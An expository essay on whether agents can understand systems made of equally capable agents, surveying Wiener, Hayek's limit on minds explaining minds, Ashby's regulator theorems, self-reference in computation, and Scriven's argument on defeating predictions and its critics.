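# Whether intelligent agents can understand systems made of agents as capable as themselves

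## The claim and the terms it needs

Astronomers can accurately predict a comet's position months ahead, but political scientists often name the wrong winner of an election, even with polls, census data and earlier results. The usual explanation is that a society is more complicated than a solar system. Another is that an electorate, unlike a comet, consists of people about as clever as the person forecasting them. On this view, human scientists understand economies, states and organisations poorly because the parts of those systems are their intellectual equals, and only a more capable investigator could do much better.

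The claim, here called the parity claim, has no standard statement. It appears in asides and in arguments for related conclusions, and the people who come closest to it usually mean something slightly different. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener was answering friends who hoped to apply the methods of natural science to anthropology, sociology and economics. He thought they were too optimistic. He argued that precise science has succeeded where the phenomenon is well isolated from the observer, as with stars, which we are too small to move, and single atoms, which we are too large to care about. Social scientists lack this isolation because they study people on their own scale, so their runs of data are short and the inquiry itself disturbs the people studied, as when a missionary fixes a mistaken grammar by writing it down. Wiener wrote that we are "too much in tune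 with the objects of our investigation" to make good probes.

Wiener compares size, lifespan and influence, not intelligence, so his argument differs from the parity claim, though the two sound alike. By his reasoning, an unintelligent observer who lived ten thousand years and had no influence on the market would make a better economist than a genius with an ordinary lifespan.

*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026), a review of computer models of society, holds that a system grows more complex as its agents grow more intelligent, and gives land combat as a case where a fairly small number of agents is enough to make events unpredictable. This claim concerns the agents' absolute intelligence, which does not depend on who is studying them. In *Accommodating Symmetry* (2009), the economist Esther-Mirjam Sent instead compares social scientists with the people they study. She calls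 symmetry a deep epistemological problem for the social sciences, and asks how social scientists who differ from the people they study can offer an intimate view of them, and what their privileged position is based on. The parity claim concerns the case where the two groups do not differ.

### The argument in premises

Stated as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. To understand a system, an investigator must model its components.
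2. An investigator cannot adequately model an agent at its own intellectual level.
3. Human scientists are at the intellectual level of the components of human systems.
4. So human scientists are badly placed to understand human systems.
5. A more capable investigator would be better placed.

A component is a part of a system that can be described by itself; here it is usually an agent, such as a person in an economy. An investigator is anyone who tries to understand the system. An agent's intellectual level is its general capacity to model, calculate and plan, compared with that of another agent. Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, similarly treats what he calls cognitive complexity as a relation between a scenario and an observer. He proposes to measure it by the time an observer from the intended group needs to understand a model. By such a measure, how hard a system is to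 understand depends on who is trying to understand it.

Premise 1 is more open to dispute than it looks. *Understanding complexity via network theory* (2020) contrasts reductionist researchers, who first work out what each agent is like in isolation and then ask how the agents act together, with complexity scientists, who start with the patterns of interaction and study the individual agents afterwards. If the second approach works, an investigator can learn a good deal about a system before having a decent model of its parts.

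The parts may also be smaller than whole minds. In a 1956 essay on general systems theory, the economist Kenneth Boulding suggested that the unit of a social organisation is perhaps the role, meaning the side of a person that the organisation involves. An economist modelling a cashier can then leave out the cashier's views on marriage. Boulding did not think the separation was ever complete, because people adapt to their roles and also change them, but even a partial separation weakens the requirement in premise 1. He also arranged systems in nine levels, from static frameworks through clockworks, thermostats and cells up to societies and beyond. He observed that most economic theory was still at the clockwork level, six levels below its subject, but that anyone trying to manipulate an economy was almost certainly better off knowing some economics.

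Much in premise 2 depends on what "adequately" means. Friedrich Hayek defended an absolute version, in which no mind can fully explain another mind as complex as itself. In a milder version, equally complex minds can model each other, but only badly, and how badly can vary.

A standard assumption in economics casts doubt on premise 3, which should be the safe one because both sides are human. In models with "rational expectations", agents forecast the future in the way the model itself implies. In *Contradictions within economic theory* (2023), the economist Asher Meir asks how every agent in the economy can know the equilibrium of such a model when economists need much effort and computer time to find it. *The trouble with rational expectations in heterogeneous agent models* (2025) shows that the problem is worse when agents differ from one another. To forecast an interest rate, each agent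 has to forecast a whole distribution across the population, which leads to equations that the best available computing methods can solve only with difficulty or not at all. Such models make the component much more capable than the investigator. In *Sargent and the unbearable lightness of symmetry*, Sent (1998) traces how Thomas Sargent, a leading developer of rational expectations, ran into the problem of symmetry between analysts and actors and could not solve it.

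The 2025 essay concludes that economists should replace the assumption, because real people plausibly don't behave as it says. This supports premise 3 but also weakens its force. If people decide by simpler means than the theory supposes, a scientist may not need to match their full capacity to model their decisions. For example, a voter may spend ten minutes on a decision that a research group studies for ten years.

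The step to (5) needs a further premise, because equals doing badly does not imply that superiors do well. If a diary is locked in a safe, two people of the same intelligence cannot read it, and neither can a much cleverer third person. To reach (5), we must also assume that the difficulty depends on how capable the investigator is relative to the agents being studied, and that it shrinks as the investigator's advantage grows. Some difficulties would be the same for a cleverer investigator. For example, *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) lists among the special problems of social systems that there is usually just one realisation to study, one human history, with no set of equivalent systems to compare it with.

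When an agent correctly predicts less capable opponents, it can be hard to tell whether its superiority is the reason. Wiener recalls that Napoleon, fighting the Austrians in Italy, could count on their being too hidebound to exploit the new methods of war, and that Nelson could rely on similar weaknesses in the fleets he faced. Both commanders seem more capable than their opponents, but Wiener credits the opponents' known record, "as exhibited statistically in the past of their actions", which an equally capable commander could also have consulted.

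### Four senses of "understand"

The strength of the argument also depends on what "understand" means. Understanding a system can mean predicting which particular outcome will occur, predicting averages and patterns, explaining the mechanism, or being able to intervene with known effect. People often have one of these abilities without the others.

A commuter who has driven the ring road for ten years knows that it jams at half past five on weekdays, but may have no idea why. A traffic engineer can explain it. On a crowded road, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder to be safe, and some way back the cars stop, though nothing is blocking the road. The engineer still cannot say which driver will start tomorrow's jam. Neither the commuter's knowledge nor the engineer's is enough to decide what to do about the jams. If the city widens the road, it may be just as full a few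 years later because people who used to take the train now drive.

Prediction, intervention and explanation are also separable in elections. A polling firm can forecast vote shares without a theory of why people vote as they do. A campaign that sends canvassers to a random half of its streets and then compares turnout learns what canvassing does there, but not who will win. Historians explain landslides that nobody foresaw. Deirdre McCloskey's *If You're So Smart* argues that economists and other social experts are generally in the historians' position: they can tell wise stories about the past but cannot profitably predict. Intervention without explanation is common in medicine, which Boulding placed uneasily between magic and science, since we sometimes manage to cooperate with living systems that we do not understand.

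An election also shows that a good forecast of an average can be a bad forecast of an outcome. Suppose there are two candidates, and a method whose errors on vote share follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. It puts one candidate at 51 per cent. That candidate loses if the forecast is more than one point too high, which is half a standard deviation. In races this close, a method that is usually within two points will therefore name the wrong winner about 31 per cent of the time. The astronomer has an advantage partly because nobody asks him to predict where each grain of dust in the comet's tail will go.

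Even perfect prediction in detail might not amount to understanding, because a prediction has to be in the same terms as the question it answers. In *The Study of Man*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1961) considers Laplace's imaginary mind, which knows the position and velocity of every particle and computes all their later positions. Polanyi argues that a list of atomic positions does not tell someone who has planted primroses whether they will flower next spring, unless the mind can go beyond the atoms and tell whether they amount to a primrose in bloom.

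Premise 2 matters most for detailed prediction, where one person's unexpected idea can change the result. It matters less for averages. A shop manager can know that sales will rise in December without matching any customer's mind, provided that the customers' quirks cancel out, which happens if people choose more or less independently. In markets and elections, people watch one another, so their quirks can add up instead.

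### Who investigates, and what

So far the investigator has been one person, but scientists seldom work alone. Edge's *Collective Awareness* estimates that weather prediction has cost at least 100 billion dollars, and probably closer to a trillion, since the first numerical forecast in 1950. Meteorologists are presumably no cleverer than they were then, but they have gained satellites, computers and a written record of their mistakes. A single economist may be about as capable as a single shopper, but premise 3 needs separate support when the investigator is a whole profession with its libraries and machines.

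Wiener denied that a community is more intelligent because it is larger. He thought the state "stupider than most of its components", because people seeking money and power control its means of communication. The subjects of a study also organise. The banks that a central bank studies employ economists, buy similar computers and read the central bank's papers. Investigators who organise may therefore be more capable than any individual subject, but only as capable as the institutions their subjects form.

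What is being studied also varies. Understanding one equal, as a chess player tries to do by going through a rival's old games, is a different task from understanding many equals who interact. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a paper on using language models to simulate societies, notes that even a full understanding of personal behaviour may leave social phenomena unexplained. This may be partly because the number of combinations of choices grows quickly with the number of people. If ten people each choose between two options, there are 1,024 combinations; with thirty people there are over a billion. The growth doesn't depend on intelligence, since thirty light switches have just as many settings. But people, unlike switches, may each choose by guessing what the others will do.

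Understanding oneself is a third task, in which the investigator's model is part of what it has to cover. Social science often mixes this task with the other two, because economists, for example, are part of the economy they study. History can help separate them, because a historian of the Roman Republic studies many equals, none of whom can read the historian's book and change their behavior. The historian should share much of the economist's difficulty if the parity claim is right, but should face only the usual problem of lost records if the difficulty comes from observers influencing the people they study.

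### Rival explanations

Other explanations for the same poor record don't depend on comparing the capabilities of minds. The most familiar is complexity. Dirk Helbing, in *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* (2010), calls social systems the most complex we know, with important variables that are often unknown or hard to measure. Scientific American's *Is "Social Science" an Oxymoron?* points out that people differ from one another, while all neutrons are identical. A third explanation holds that people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it wrong, whoever made it. *Reflexivity and fragility*, a paper on method in the human sciences, replies that such influence matters less than fragility, meaning causal relations that hold only occasionally.

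Some explanations concern how research is done. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) attributes differences in precision between sciences to how each handles its auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions about apparatus and data analysis that any test relies on. An online essay, *Are the social sciences challenging because of fundamental difficulties or imposed ones*, suggests that privacy and research ethics hold social scientists back more than the subject does.

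The most direct opponents of the parity claim argue that likeness helps us understand a system. Polanyi held that we can observe feats of intelligence only by identifying with the person who performs them, and Boulding wrote that in human affairs we have "an inside track", because we are the systems we are studying.

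## The view that a mind cannot model its equals

The economist Friedrich Hayek also thought that people have inside knowledge of one another, but he denied that it could ever become a full explanation. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on the foundations of psychology, he argued that there is an absolute limit on how well a mind can explain its equals. If he was right, a human brain can work out in general how human brains function but can never predict in detail what one of them will do.

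### Hayek's argument

The argument rests on Hayek's theory of perception, in which the nervous system sorts stimuli by responding alike to some and differently to others. A quality such as redness consists entirely in these responses. Hayek therefore described the mind as an apparatus of classification. On this view, explaining something is a more elaborate kind of sorting, in which the brain builds a model from elements whose behaviour it already knows. With the model, a person can say which elements a result depended on and how it would have changed if one of them had been different.

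Hayek then compared the apparatus with the things it classifies. A packer who grades apples by whether they are red, large or bruised describes each apple under three headings but needs eight bins, one for each combination. Ten headings require 1,024 bins, and n headings require 2^n. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of headings, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of classes it must respond to differently. By these measures, the apparatus is always far more complex than anything it can classify. He expected the gap to be even wider for explanation, because a model must represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one.

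He illustrated this with two machines. One sorts objects by length, so it needs a different response for each of many lengths, though each object has only one length. The other is a calculating machine that can show no number above 999,999,999. It cannot show how many different calculations it can perform, because 500,000,000 pairs of numbers add up to 999,999,999, nearly as many add up to 999,999,998, and so on down.

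Hayek concluded from this that only a brain of a higher order of complexity could explain ours in detail, and that such a brain could not explain itself. He also thought we could not get around this limit by explaining one thought at a time. A mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so fully explaining one would require fully explaining the whole mind.

A popular saying makes a similar claim, that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be "so simple that we couldn't". People usually credit it to Emerson Pugh, but its origin is uncertain. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who attributed it to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to around 1938. O'Toole found nothing earlier in print, so the 1938 date depends on the son's word. By 1980, writers were also crediting the biologist Lyall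 Watson. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* instead credits the IBM engineer Emerson W. Pugh, who was born in 1929 and would have been about nine in 1938.

The saying holds only if brains always become harder to understand at least as fast as they become better at understanding. That may be false. If a larger brain consists mostly of more copies of the same circuit, it could be much more capable than a smaller one but hardly any harder to explain.

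### From brains to societies

Hayek thought psychology could still offer what he called explanation of the principle, which means knowing how a kind of system works without being able to predict its particular states. He distinguished this from explanation of detail. Most of us know clocks only in principle. We understand how a mechanism can turn the hands at a steady speed, but we could not say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before someone builds it. Anyone who cares enough can usually work out the details of a clock, but Hayek thought we shall probably never predict the shape of a particular ocean wave, even with a complete theory of waves, because too many variables matter. He called this a practical limit, which science can keep pushing back, but he considered the limit on a brain explaining a brain absolute.

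When Hayek turned to society, he relied mostly on the practical kind. In his essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), he ranked phenomena by the smallest number of elements an instance needs to show the features of its kind, and he placed minds and societies far above the objects of physics. Nobody can find out all the circumstances that shape a particular price, so economists can predict only patterns. Hayek compared this with the theory of natural selection, which biologists can't use to predict what species will appear next but can use to rule some things out, such as horses giving birth to winged foals. Similarly, an economist may predict that a low ceiling on rents will cause a shortage of flats without knowing who will go without one. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that the measurable aspects of events are necessarily limited in economics, unlike in physics.

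None of this requires the investigator to be the equal of the people studied, since missing data and the dispersal of knowledge among millions of people, which Hayek also stressed, would hamper a much cleverer economist too. Lewis (2017) notes a related change in Hayek's reasoning. Hayek's main case against reducing the mind to physics was computational, while his social theory after 1960 relied on emergence, the idea that relations among parts give a whole properties that the parts lack. The parity claim has to rest on Hayek's 1952 argument, because only that argument compares the investigator with the thing investigated.

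Hayek's 1952 conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. He ruled out a complete explanation of mental events in physical terms, but allowed that we can use direct knowledge of our own minds to understand what other minds will do, and "in some measure even to predict" it. Economists seldom try to derive a shopper's choices from her neurons, so Hayek's limit can't explain their poor forecasts unless it also covers models in ordinary psychological terms.

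### Counting states

One way to extend the limit is to count states instead of relying on the theory of perception. Ten on/off components, like ten people with two options each, have 1,024 joint states. A model with a distinct state for each of these needs ten on/off elements of its own, or ten bits. An investigator with a total capacity of ten bits can hold such a model but has no capacity left to record observations, work out consequences or remember the question. If the ten components represent a person, someone of equal capacity can at best become a copy of that person. Modeling N such people takes N times as many bits, so modeling a village of 500 takes 5,000 bits.

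The count supports a shortage of room, but not Hayek's claim that the classifier must be of a higher order of complexity. He found a gap between n and 2^n because he measured the two sides differently, counting the attributes that an apple has but the responses that the packer might give. The apple could also have been any of eight kinds, and three on/off switches are enough to tell eight kinds apart, so the two are equal when measured the same way. The same is true of the sorting machine, since the object with one length could have had another.

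A system can be used to predict another that is just as complex. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a heavy wheel that turns on a spring in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Once someone adjusts the circuit to match the wheel, any sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs in both, so an engineer can use whichever is handier to learn what the other would do. Nobody knows how to set one person's brain to the starting state of another's, but that is a problem of measurement and access.

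It is also unclear what "complexity" would mean for a whole person. Hayek's definitions cover headings and classes, and he gave no way of applying them to an economist or an electorate. The number of bits needed to describe something is a poor substitute, because it doesn't track intelligence. A one-terabyte disk full of random digits takes about eight trillion bits to describe exactly, yet a technician can know everything important about how it works. The counting argument would support the parity claim only if someone showed that more intelligent people take more bits to model.

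### What the theorems about regulators prove

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, has his name on two results that look like proofs of Hayek's limit. One is the law of requisite variety. Suppose various disturbances can push some important quantity, such as the temperature of a room, off its target. If a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the quantity will end up at two different values. To block every disturbance, the regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, gives the general form as

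V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, K the amount that passive buffering absorbs, and V(E) the variety left in the quantities that matter. With 1,024 possible disturbances (ten bits), eight responses (three bits) and no buffering, at least seven bits remain, which means 128 different outcomes.

The law limits how well an agent can control a system, based on the number of responses available to the agent rather than on what it knows. An astronomer can predict a comet's path without being able to change it. A central bank that understood every household but could change only one interest rate would fail to steady every household's income. Equal variety also does not imply equal intelligence, since a beginner at chess has as many legal moves as a grandmaster in the same position.

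The other result, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), connects control with knowledge. The paper considers a system, a regulator that responds to the system's state, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the response. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how spread out the outcome's probabilities are, as low as possible. Suppose that in the same state, a regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. It could lower the entropy by always picking the response that leads to whichever outcome is already more likely overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy, which leaves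 exactly one response for each state of the system.

This mapping from states to responses is all that Conant and Ashby meant by a model. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, and called them "unnecessarily complex". Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through a case with three equally likely states. If the regulator tosses a coin between two responses in one state, the two outcomes have probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If it always gives the better response in that state, the entropy is zero.

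Harwood also points out that the mapping may be constant, so a regulator that always gives the same response can satisfy the theorem, though few people would say it models anything. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that a regulator that just passes on the state it receives would also count, and that the proof assumes perfect information about that state. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a replacement with fewer assumptions. In their version, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but the beliefs may be trivial. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, still takes the 1970 theorem to establish the stronger claim that a regulator must contain a model.

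Even on that reading, the theorem would not support Hayek's claim. It sets no minimum size for the model, and a mapping can send a million states of the system to the same response.

Wentworth gives conditions under which an optimal regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information at one time and more later, and it stores as little of the earlier information as it can without performing worse. The later information determines which problem it faces, and the possible problems are so varied that any difference in what it should believe about the system would matter to at least one of them. What it stores is then equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states, given the earlier information. A research institute that must be ready for whatever a minister asks next year is roughly in this position, unlike a firm that only wants to know how many umbrellas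 to order.

Partial knowledge can also give partial control. *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* (2025) explains a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. It says that a controller needs at least one bit of information about a system for each bit of entropy it removes beyond the most that any blind controller could remove. In the post's example, a computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits and a player enters a guess. If the guess is correct, the computer prints five zeros; otherwise it prints its own string. The best blind guess leaves 4.94 bits of entropy. Seeing one digit reduces this to 4.85, seeing two to about 4.6, and seeing all five to zero. By the same calculation, seeing four digits leaves 2.8 bits, so the last digit removes more entropy than the other four together. This supports Hayek in cases where only an exact match works. But earplugs, another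 of the post's examples, block a good deal of noise without any information about it.

### Programs that contain themselves

Hayek also made an argument that does not depend on size. He wrote that a complete explanation of how our picture of the world relates to the world would have to include a reproduction of that picture, then a reproduction of the reproduction, and so on without end. He called the idea of a mind explaining itself a logical contradiction.

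Mathematicians already knew how to avoid this regress. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, implies that a programmer can write a program for any computable task so that it has access to its own complete text and can use it in the calculation. The method is to use one piece of text in two ways, as in this English instruction: print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, "print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks". Anyone who obeys it writes out the instruction itself, except for the punctuation. In the late 1940s John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on the same plan. It had a part that built whatever a tape described, a part that copied tapes, a part that controlled these two, and a tape describing all three parts. The tape didn't need to describe itself, because the machine first followed it as instructions and then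 copied it without interpreting it.

So a system can contain its own full description. This doesn't contradict the counting argument, which is about states. A program's text is fixed and may be short, but the program can pass through an enormous number of states as it runs. A ten-bit memory cannot hold a separate copy of all ten of its bits along with anything else.

A program can also have its own description without being able to predict in detail what it will do. It can inspect its text to find out how long it is or what steps it contains. But if it tries to learn its final output by simulating itself in full, the simulated program starts a simulation too, and none of them ever finishes. Sometimes there is a shortcut, as when the text plainly shows that the program will print a seven and stop, but Turing's result on the halting problem rules out a shortcut that always works.

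Hayek's regress comes from studying oneself. A program can simulate another program of equal length without starting a regress, unless the second is also simulating the first. A historian of the Roman Republic therefore does not face this regress, even if her subjects were exactly as capable as she is, because they knew nothing of her.

### Leaving things out and writing things down

The counting argument applies only to models that have a distinct state for every state of the system, and useful models seldom do. A complete model of 1,000 on/off components needs 1,000 bits. A model that tracks only how many are on needs about ten bits, because the count has 1,001 possible values.

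How well the ten-bit model predicts depends on how the components affect one another. Suppose they all come on whenever fewer than 500 are on, and all go off otherwise. Then the total determines the next total exactly, and the other 990 bits are unnecessary. Suppose instead that the components form a ring, and each is on only if exactly one of its two neighbours was on a moment ago. If just two components are on and they are far apart, four will be on at the next step, but if they have a single component between them, only two will be. The total was the same in both cases, so a model that keeps only the total cannot predict the next one. (Stephen Wolfram has argued that for some rules no shortcut exists, even when the components are very simple.) Both results hold however clever the components are. They depend on whether each component responds to the total, as shoppers may respond to a price,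 or to particular others, as people respond to their friends.

A model can also treat what it leaves out as random. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), argues that machine learning copes with complex systems by learning probability distributions that a computer can handle, even when a more complex process produced the data. An insurer does something similar when it prices policies for a thousand drivers without modelling what each driver does day to day.

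Where the detail does matter, the investigator can write it down. An investigator with ten bits of memory and a notebook of 5,000 bits can record the state of the whole village, while holding only a little of it in mind at once. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a universal machine, with a small, fixed set of internal states and an unlimited tape, can imitate any other computing machine, including those with vastly more internal states. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with only seven states and four symbols. Given enough tape, such a machine can work out what a far more intricate one will do, which Hayek's principle seems to rule out. The computation may take so long that the answer arrives after the event, and the investigator still has to get the data onto the tape. But these limits of time and observation are no greater for an investigator who is studying equals.

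Hayek partly anticipated this. He accepted that people who know only the principle on which a brain works might build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what the brain will do. He thought this no more contradictory than building a calculating machine that solves problems its designers could not. His absolute limit therefore applies to an unaided brain, and social scientists have long used external aids.

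### The comparison with Gödel

In a 1962 essay, "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility", Hayek suggested that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a special case of a more general principle, that a mind is always governed by some rules it cannot state. Gödel had proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program could list, then there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system can prove the first one's consistency but not its own, which resembles Hayek's idea that only a more complex brain could explain a given brain.

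Hayek's argument resembles Gödel's theorem mostly on the surface. Gödel's proof works because arithmetic can encode statements about its own proofs, so it depends on the sort of self-description that Hayek thought contradictory. The theorem also gives no reason to expect special trouble with equals. Ordinary arithmetic can check any proof in set theory, a much stronger system, line by line. Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from axioms, whereas a pollster predicting a town's vote lacks facts about the town. Hayek offered no proof of the general principle. His argument is closer to Georg Cantor's theorem, which he also cited, that any collection has more possible sub-collections than members. Three switches were enough for the packer's eight bins because a collection of three has eight sub-collections.

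### What a more capable investigator would gain

If Hayek was right, a higher-order brain could model our minds in a way we never can, though it could not model its own any better than we can model ours. Its advantage would come from its greater complexity, as the parity claim requires.

By the counting argument, greater capacity helps much less with modeling societies than with modeling individuals. An investigator with twenty bits can model one ten-bit person completely and have ten bits to spare, but it cannot fully model three such people. An investigator a hundred times as capable as a person could model at most 99 people and still have room to think, so it could not fully model a town of 10,000. To model a society fully, an investigator must be more capable than each member by a factor larger than the number of members. If such investigators became common and began to trade and vote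 among themselves, they would form a society of equals, and fully modeling that society would require an investigator more capable than them by the same factor.

With coarse models, the gain from greater intelligence could be much larger or close to nothing. A cleverer investigator might notice that a ten-bit summary is enough where everyone else has tried to track a thousand components, but if no such summary exists, cleverness alone won't supply one. The people who built the machine Hayek imagined would have its predictions, but, as he said of calculating machines, they could know beforehand only that a result would satisfy certain conditions. Their own explanation of the mind might therefore still go no further than the principle on which it works.

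## The view that equals can defeat each other's predictions

Hayek's limit would apply even to a mind that did not care who was studying it, but Scriven's argument starts with people who do not want others to predict them. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven set out to prove that nobody can predict the choice of an agent who wants to defeat the prediction and can work out what the prediction will be. He concluded that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do. This is close to the parity claim, because psychologists have roughly the same abilities and read the same journals.

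### Scriven's proof

Scriven called an agent contrapredictive if it wants above all to falsify predictions of what it will choose. He thought this motive common in cards, business, love and war. For example, a general may be able to attack from the north or the south. The northern route is slightly better, but surprise matters more to her than the difference, so she will attack from whichever side the enemy does not expect.

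The theorem requires an agent that is contrapredictive and chooses rationally between at least two options. The agent must also know all the predictor's information, including the predictor's methods, and be able to work out what follows from it in time. Suppose that the enemy's information implies that the general will attack from the north, and that she will. The general has the same information, so she reaches the same conclusion and knows that the enemy has reached it. She therefore attacks from the south, which contradicts the supposition. So the enemy's information either implies no prediction or implies a false one, in which case part of the information was false.

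The general could also just toss a coin. With n options, a random choice leaves the predictor one chance in n of being right. Scriven thought this a sensible policy for agents who are unsure what the predictor knows, but it makes a person only as unpredictable as a coin. Repeating the predictor's calculation works better, because a definite prediction then always fails. The gain is 1/n of the value of surprise, which is half of that value with two options but only a tenth with ten. Scriven added that an agent can falsify predictions of frequencies just as easily. If the predictor concludes that the agent will choose the north r per cent of the time, the agent can choose it 100 − r per cent of the time. (This rule fails when r is 50, though any other frequency would then do.)

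Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can spoil it, and they could avoid the problem by keeping the prediction secret. Secrecy does not help against Scriven's agent, who works out the prediction without being told. Information such as a spy's report would help if the agent didn't know the predictor had it. But acting on the information may reveal that the predictor has it, so Scriven advised saving it until there is a great deal to gain. Others might object that observers often learn more about people than people know about themselves, but Scriven replied that people can employ observers of their own.

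A third party who watches both the general and her enemy can predict an attack from the south if he knows that the enemy expects one from the north and that the general will do the opposite. Scriven answered that this fails if the general also wants to prove the third party wrong and knows what he knows. If she has more than two options, the third party learns less anyway, because knowing that she won't attack from the north rules out only one of them. Scriven conceded that the number of predictors an agent can prove wrong is at most one less than its number of options. If the general can attack only from the north or the south, and one observer predicts north while another predicts south, one of them will be right whatever she does.

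### Who can finish the calculation

Lewis and Richardson argued in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the proof depends on a hidden premise. The predictor's failure is meaningful only if the predictor has perfect information and enough computing power to finish its calculation, because otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. The agent, which they called the avoider, must also be able to finish its calculation, or it will not find out what to avoid. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both can have enough at the same time, an assumption Lewis and Richardson called the Compatibility Premise.

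They drew one diagram for the case where the premise is true and one for the case where it is false. In both, the vertical axis shows how much calculation the predictor can do, and the horizontal axis shows how much the avoider can do. The predictor finishes its calculation in a region towards the top, and the avoider finishes in a region towards the right. If the premise is true, the two regions overlap in the upper right-hand corner, where both sides can do a great deal of calculation. If it is false, the regions never overlap, so at every point at least one side fails to finish.

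Suppose, for example, that each side can finish its calculation only if it has more steps than the other. A predictor with 1,000 steps finishes against an avoider with 900, and its prediction comes true because the avoider runs out of time before learning it. Against an avoider with 1,100 steps, the predictor does not finish and has to guess, and the avoider may be able to work out the guess and avoid it. If both have 1,000 steps, neither finishes, and each can only guess what the other will do. Under this rule, the two sides can't both finish, because they can't each have more steps than the other.

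Lewis and Richardson found no reason to accept the premise that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations against each other. They thought it seems plausible only because of an ambiguity. A powerful enough predictor can finish against any given avoider, and a powerful enough avoider can finish against any given predictor, and it is easy to confuse these two facts with the premise. Without the premise, Scriven's argument shows that for every predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict, but not that there is some avoider that no predictor can predict.

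Scriven could try to do without the premise by imagining an avoider who delays choosing until it has finished calculating, however long that takes. Lewis and Richardson accepted that an avoider's limit could be as high as anyone likes, but not that it could have no limit. If an avoider could be unlimited, so could a predictor, and if either finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make the premise true. The premise could therefore be false only if both calculated forever, which Lewis and Richardson did not accept as possible even in principle. They also rejected the suggestion that the predictor should simply reverse its first answer, because the avoider acts against the final answer, however many times the predictor reverses itself.

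If Lewis and Richardson were right, whoever can calculate more would win, and neither would be guaranteed to win if they were equal. A more capable investigator would be better placed, which agrees with the parity claim. But so would an investigator of ordinary intelligence with a faster computer or a later deadline, because the outcome depends on how much calculation each side can do. In the example above, the size of the advantage makes no difference. A predictor with 1,001 steps does as well against an avoider with 1,000 as a predictor with a million would.

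### What makes the prediction fail

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) asked how a prediction could be bound to fail in a deterministic universe, where the present state and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. They distinguished an external predictor, which is outside the universe and cannot affect it, from an embedded predictor, which is part of the world it predicts. In their main example, an embedded predictor must write down by a fixed time whether a voter will choose 0 or 1 in a referendum. The voter sees the prediction and does the opposite. If P is the prediction and A is the action, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the voter ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. Rummens and Cuypers denied that speed of calculation causes the failure.

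This voter doesn't need to calculate anything, and a very simple machine could do the same. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". The box defeats any predictor that has to reveal its prediction, however intelligent the predictor is. So the components' intelligence relative to the investigator's matters only when they have to work out the prediction for themselves. If someone tells them the prediction, they can prove the investigator wrong even if they are far less capable.

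Rummens and Cuypers attributed the failure to the embedded predictor's answer being a physical event. The initial state of the universe and its laws determine both what the predictor writes and what the voter does. Requiring these to match adds a third equation for only two unknowns, so there may be no solution. An external predictor's answer is a third unknown, which can take whatever value matches the action. On this view, Scriven was wrong to say that the information implies no correct prediction, because it implies what the voter will do. Even the embedded predictor can know that if it writes 0, the voter will choose 1, but it can't correct its answer by writing 1, because the voter would then choose 0.

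The philosopher Victor Gijsbers instead attributed the failure to the limits of computation. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers argued that even an external predictor fails if it uses an algorithm that the agent can also run. He compared this with Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Dorst outlines the proof in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to build a second program that checks whether it will itself stop, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no, so the answer is wrong in both cases. Takács also reports Rummens's reply that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on human agents.

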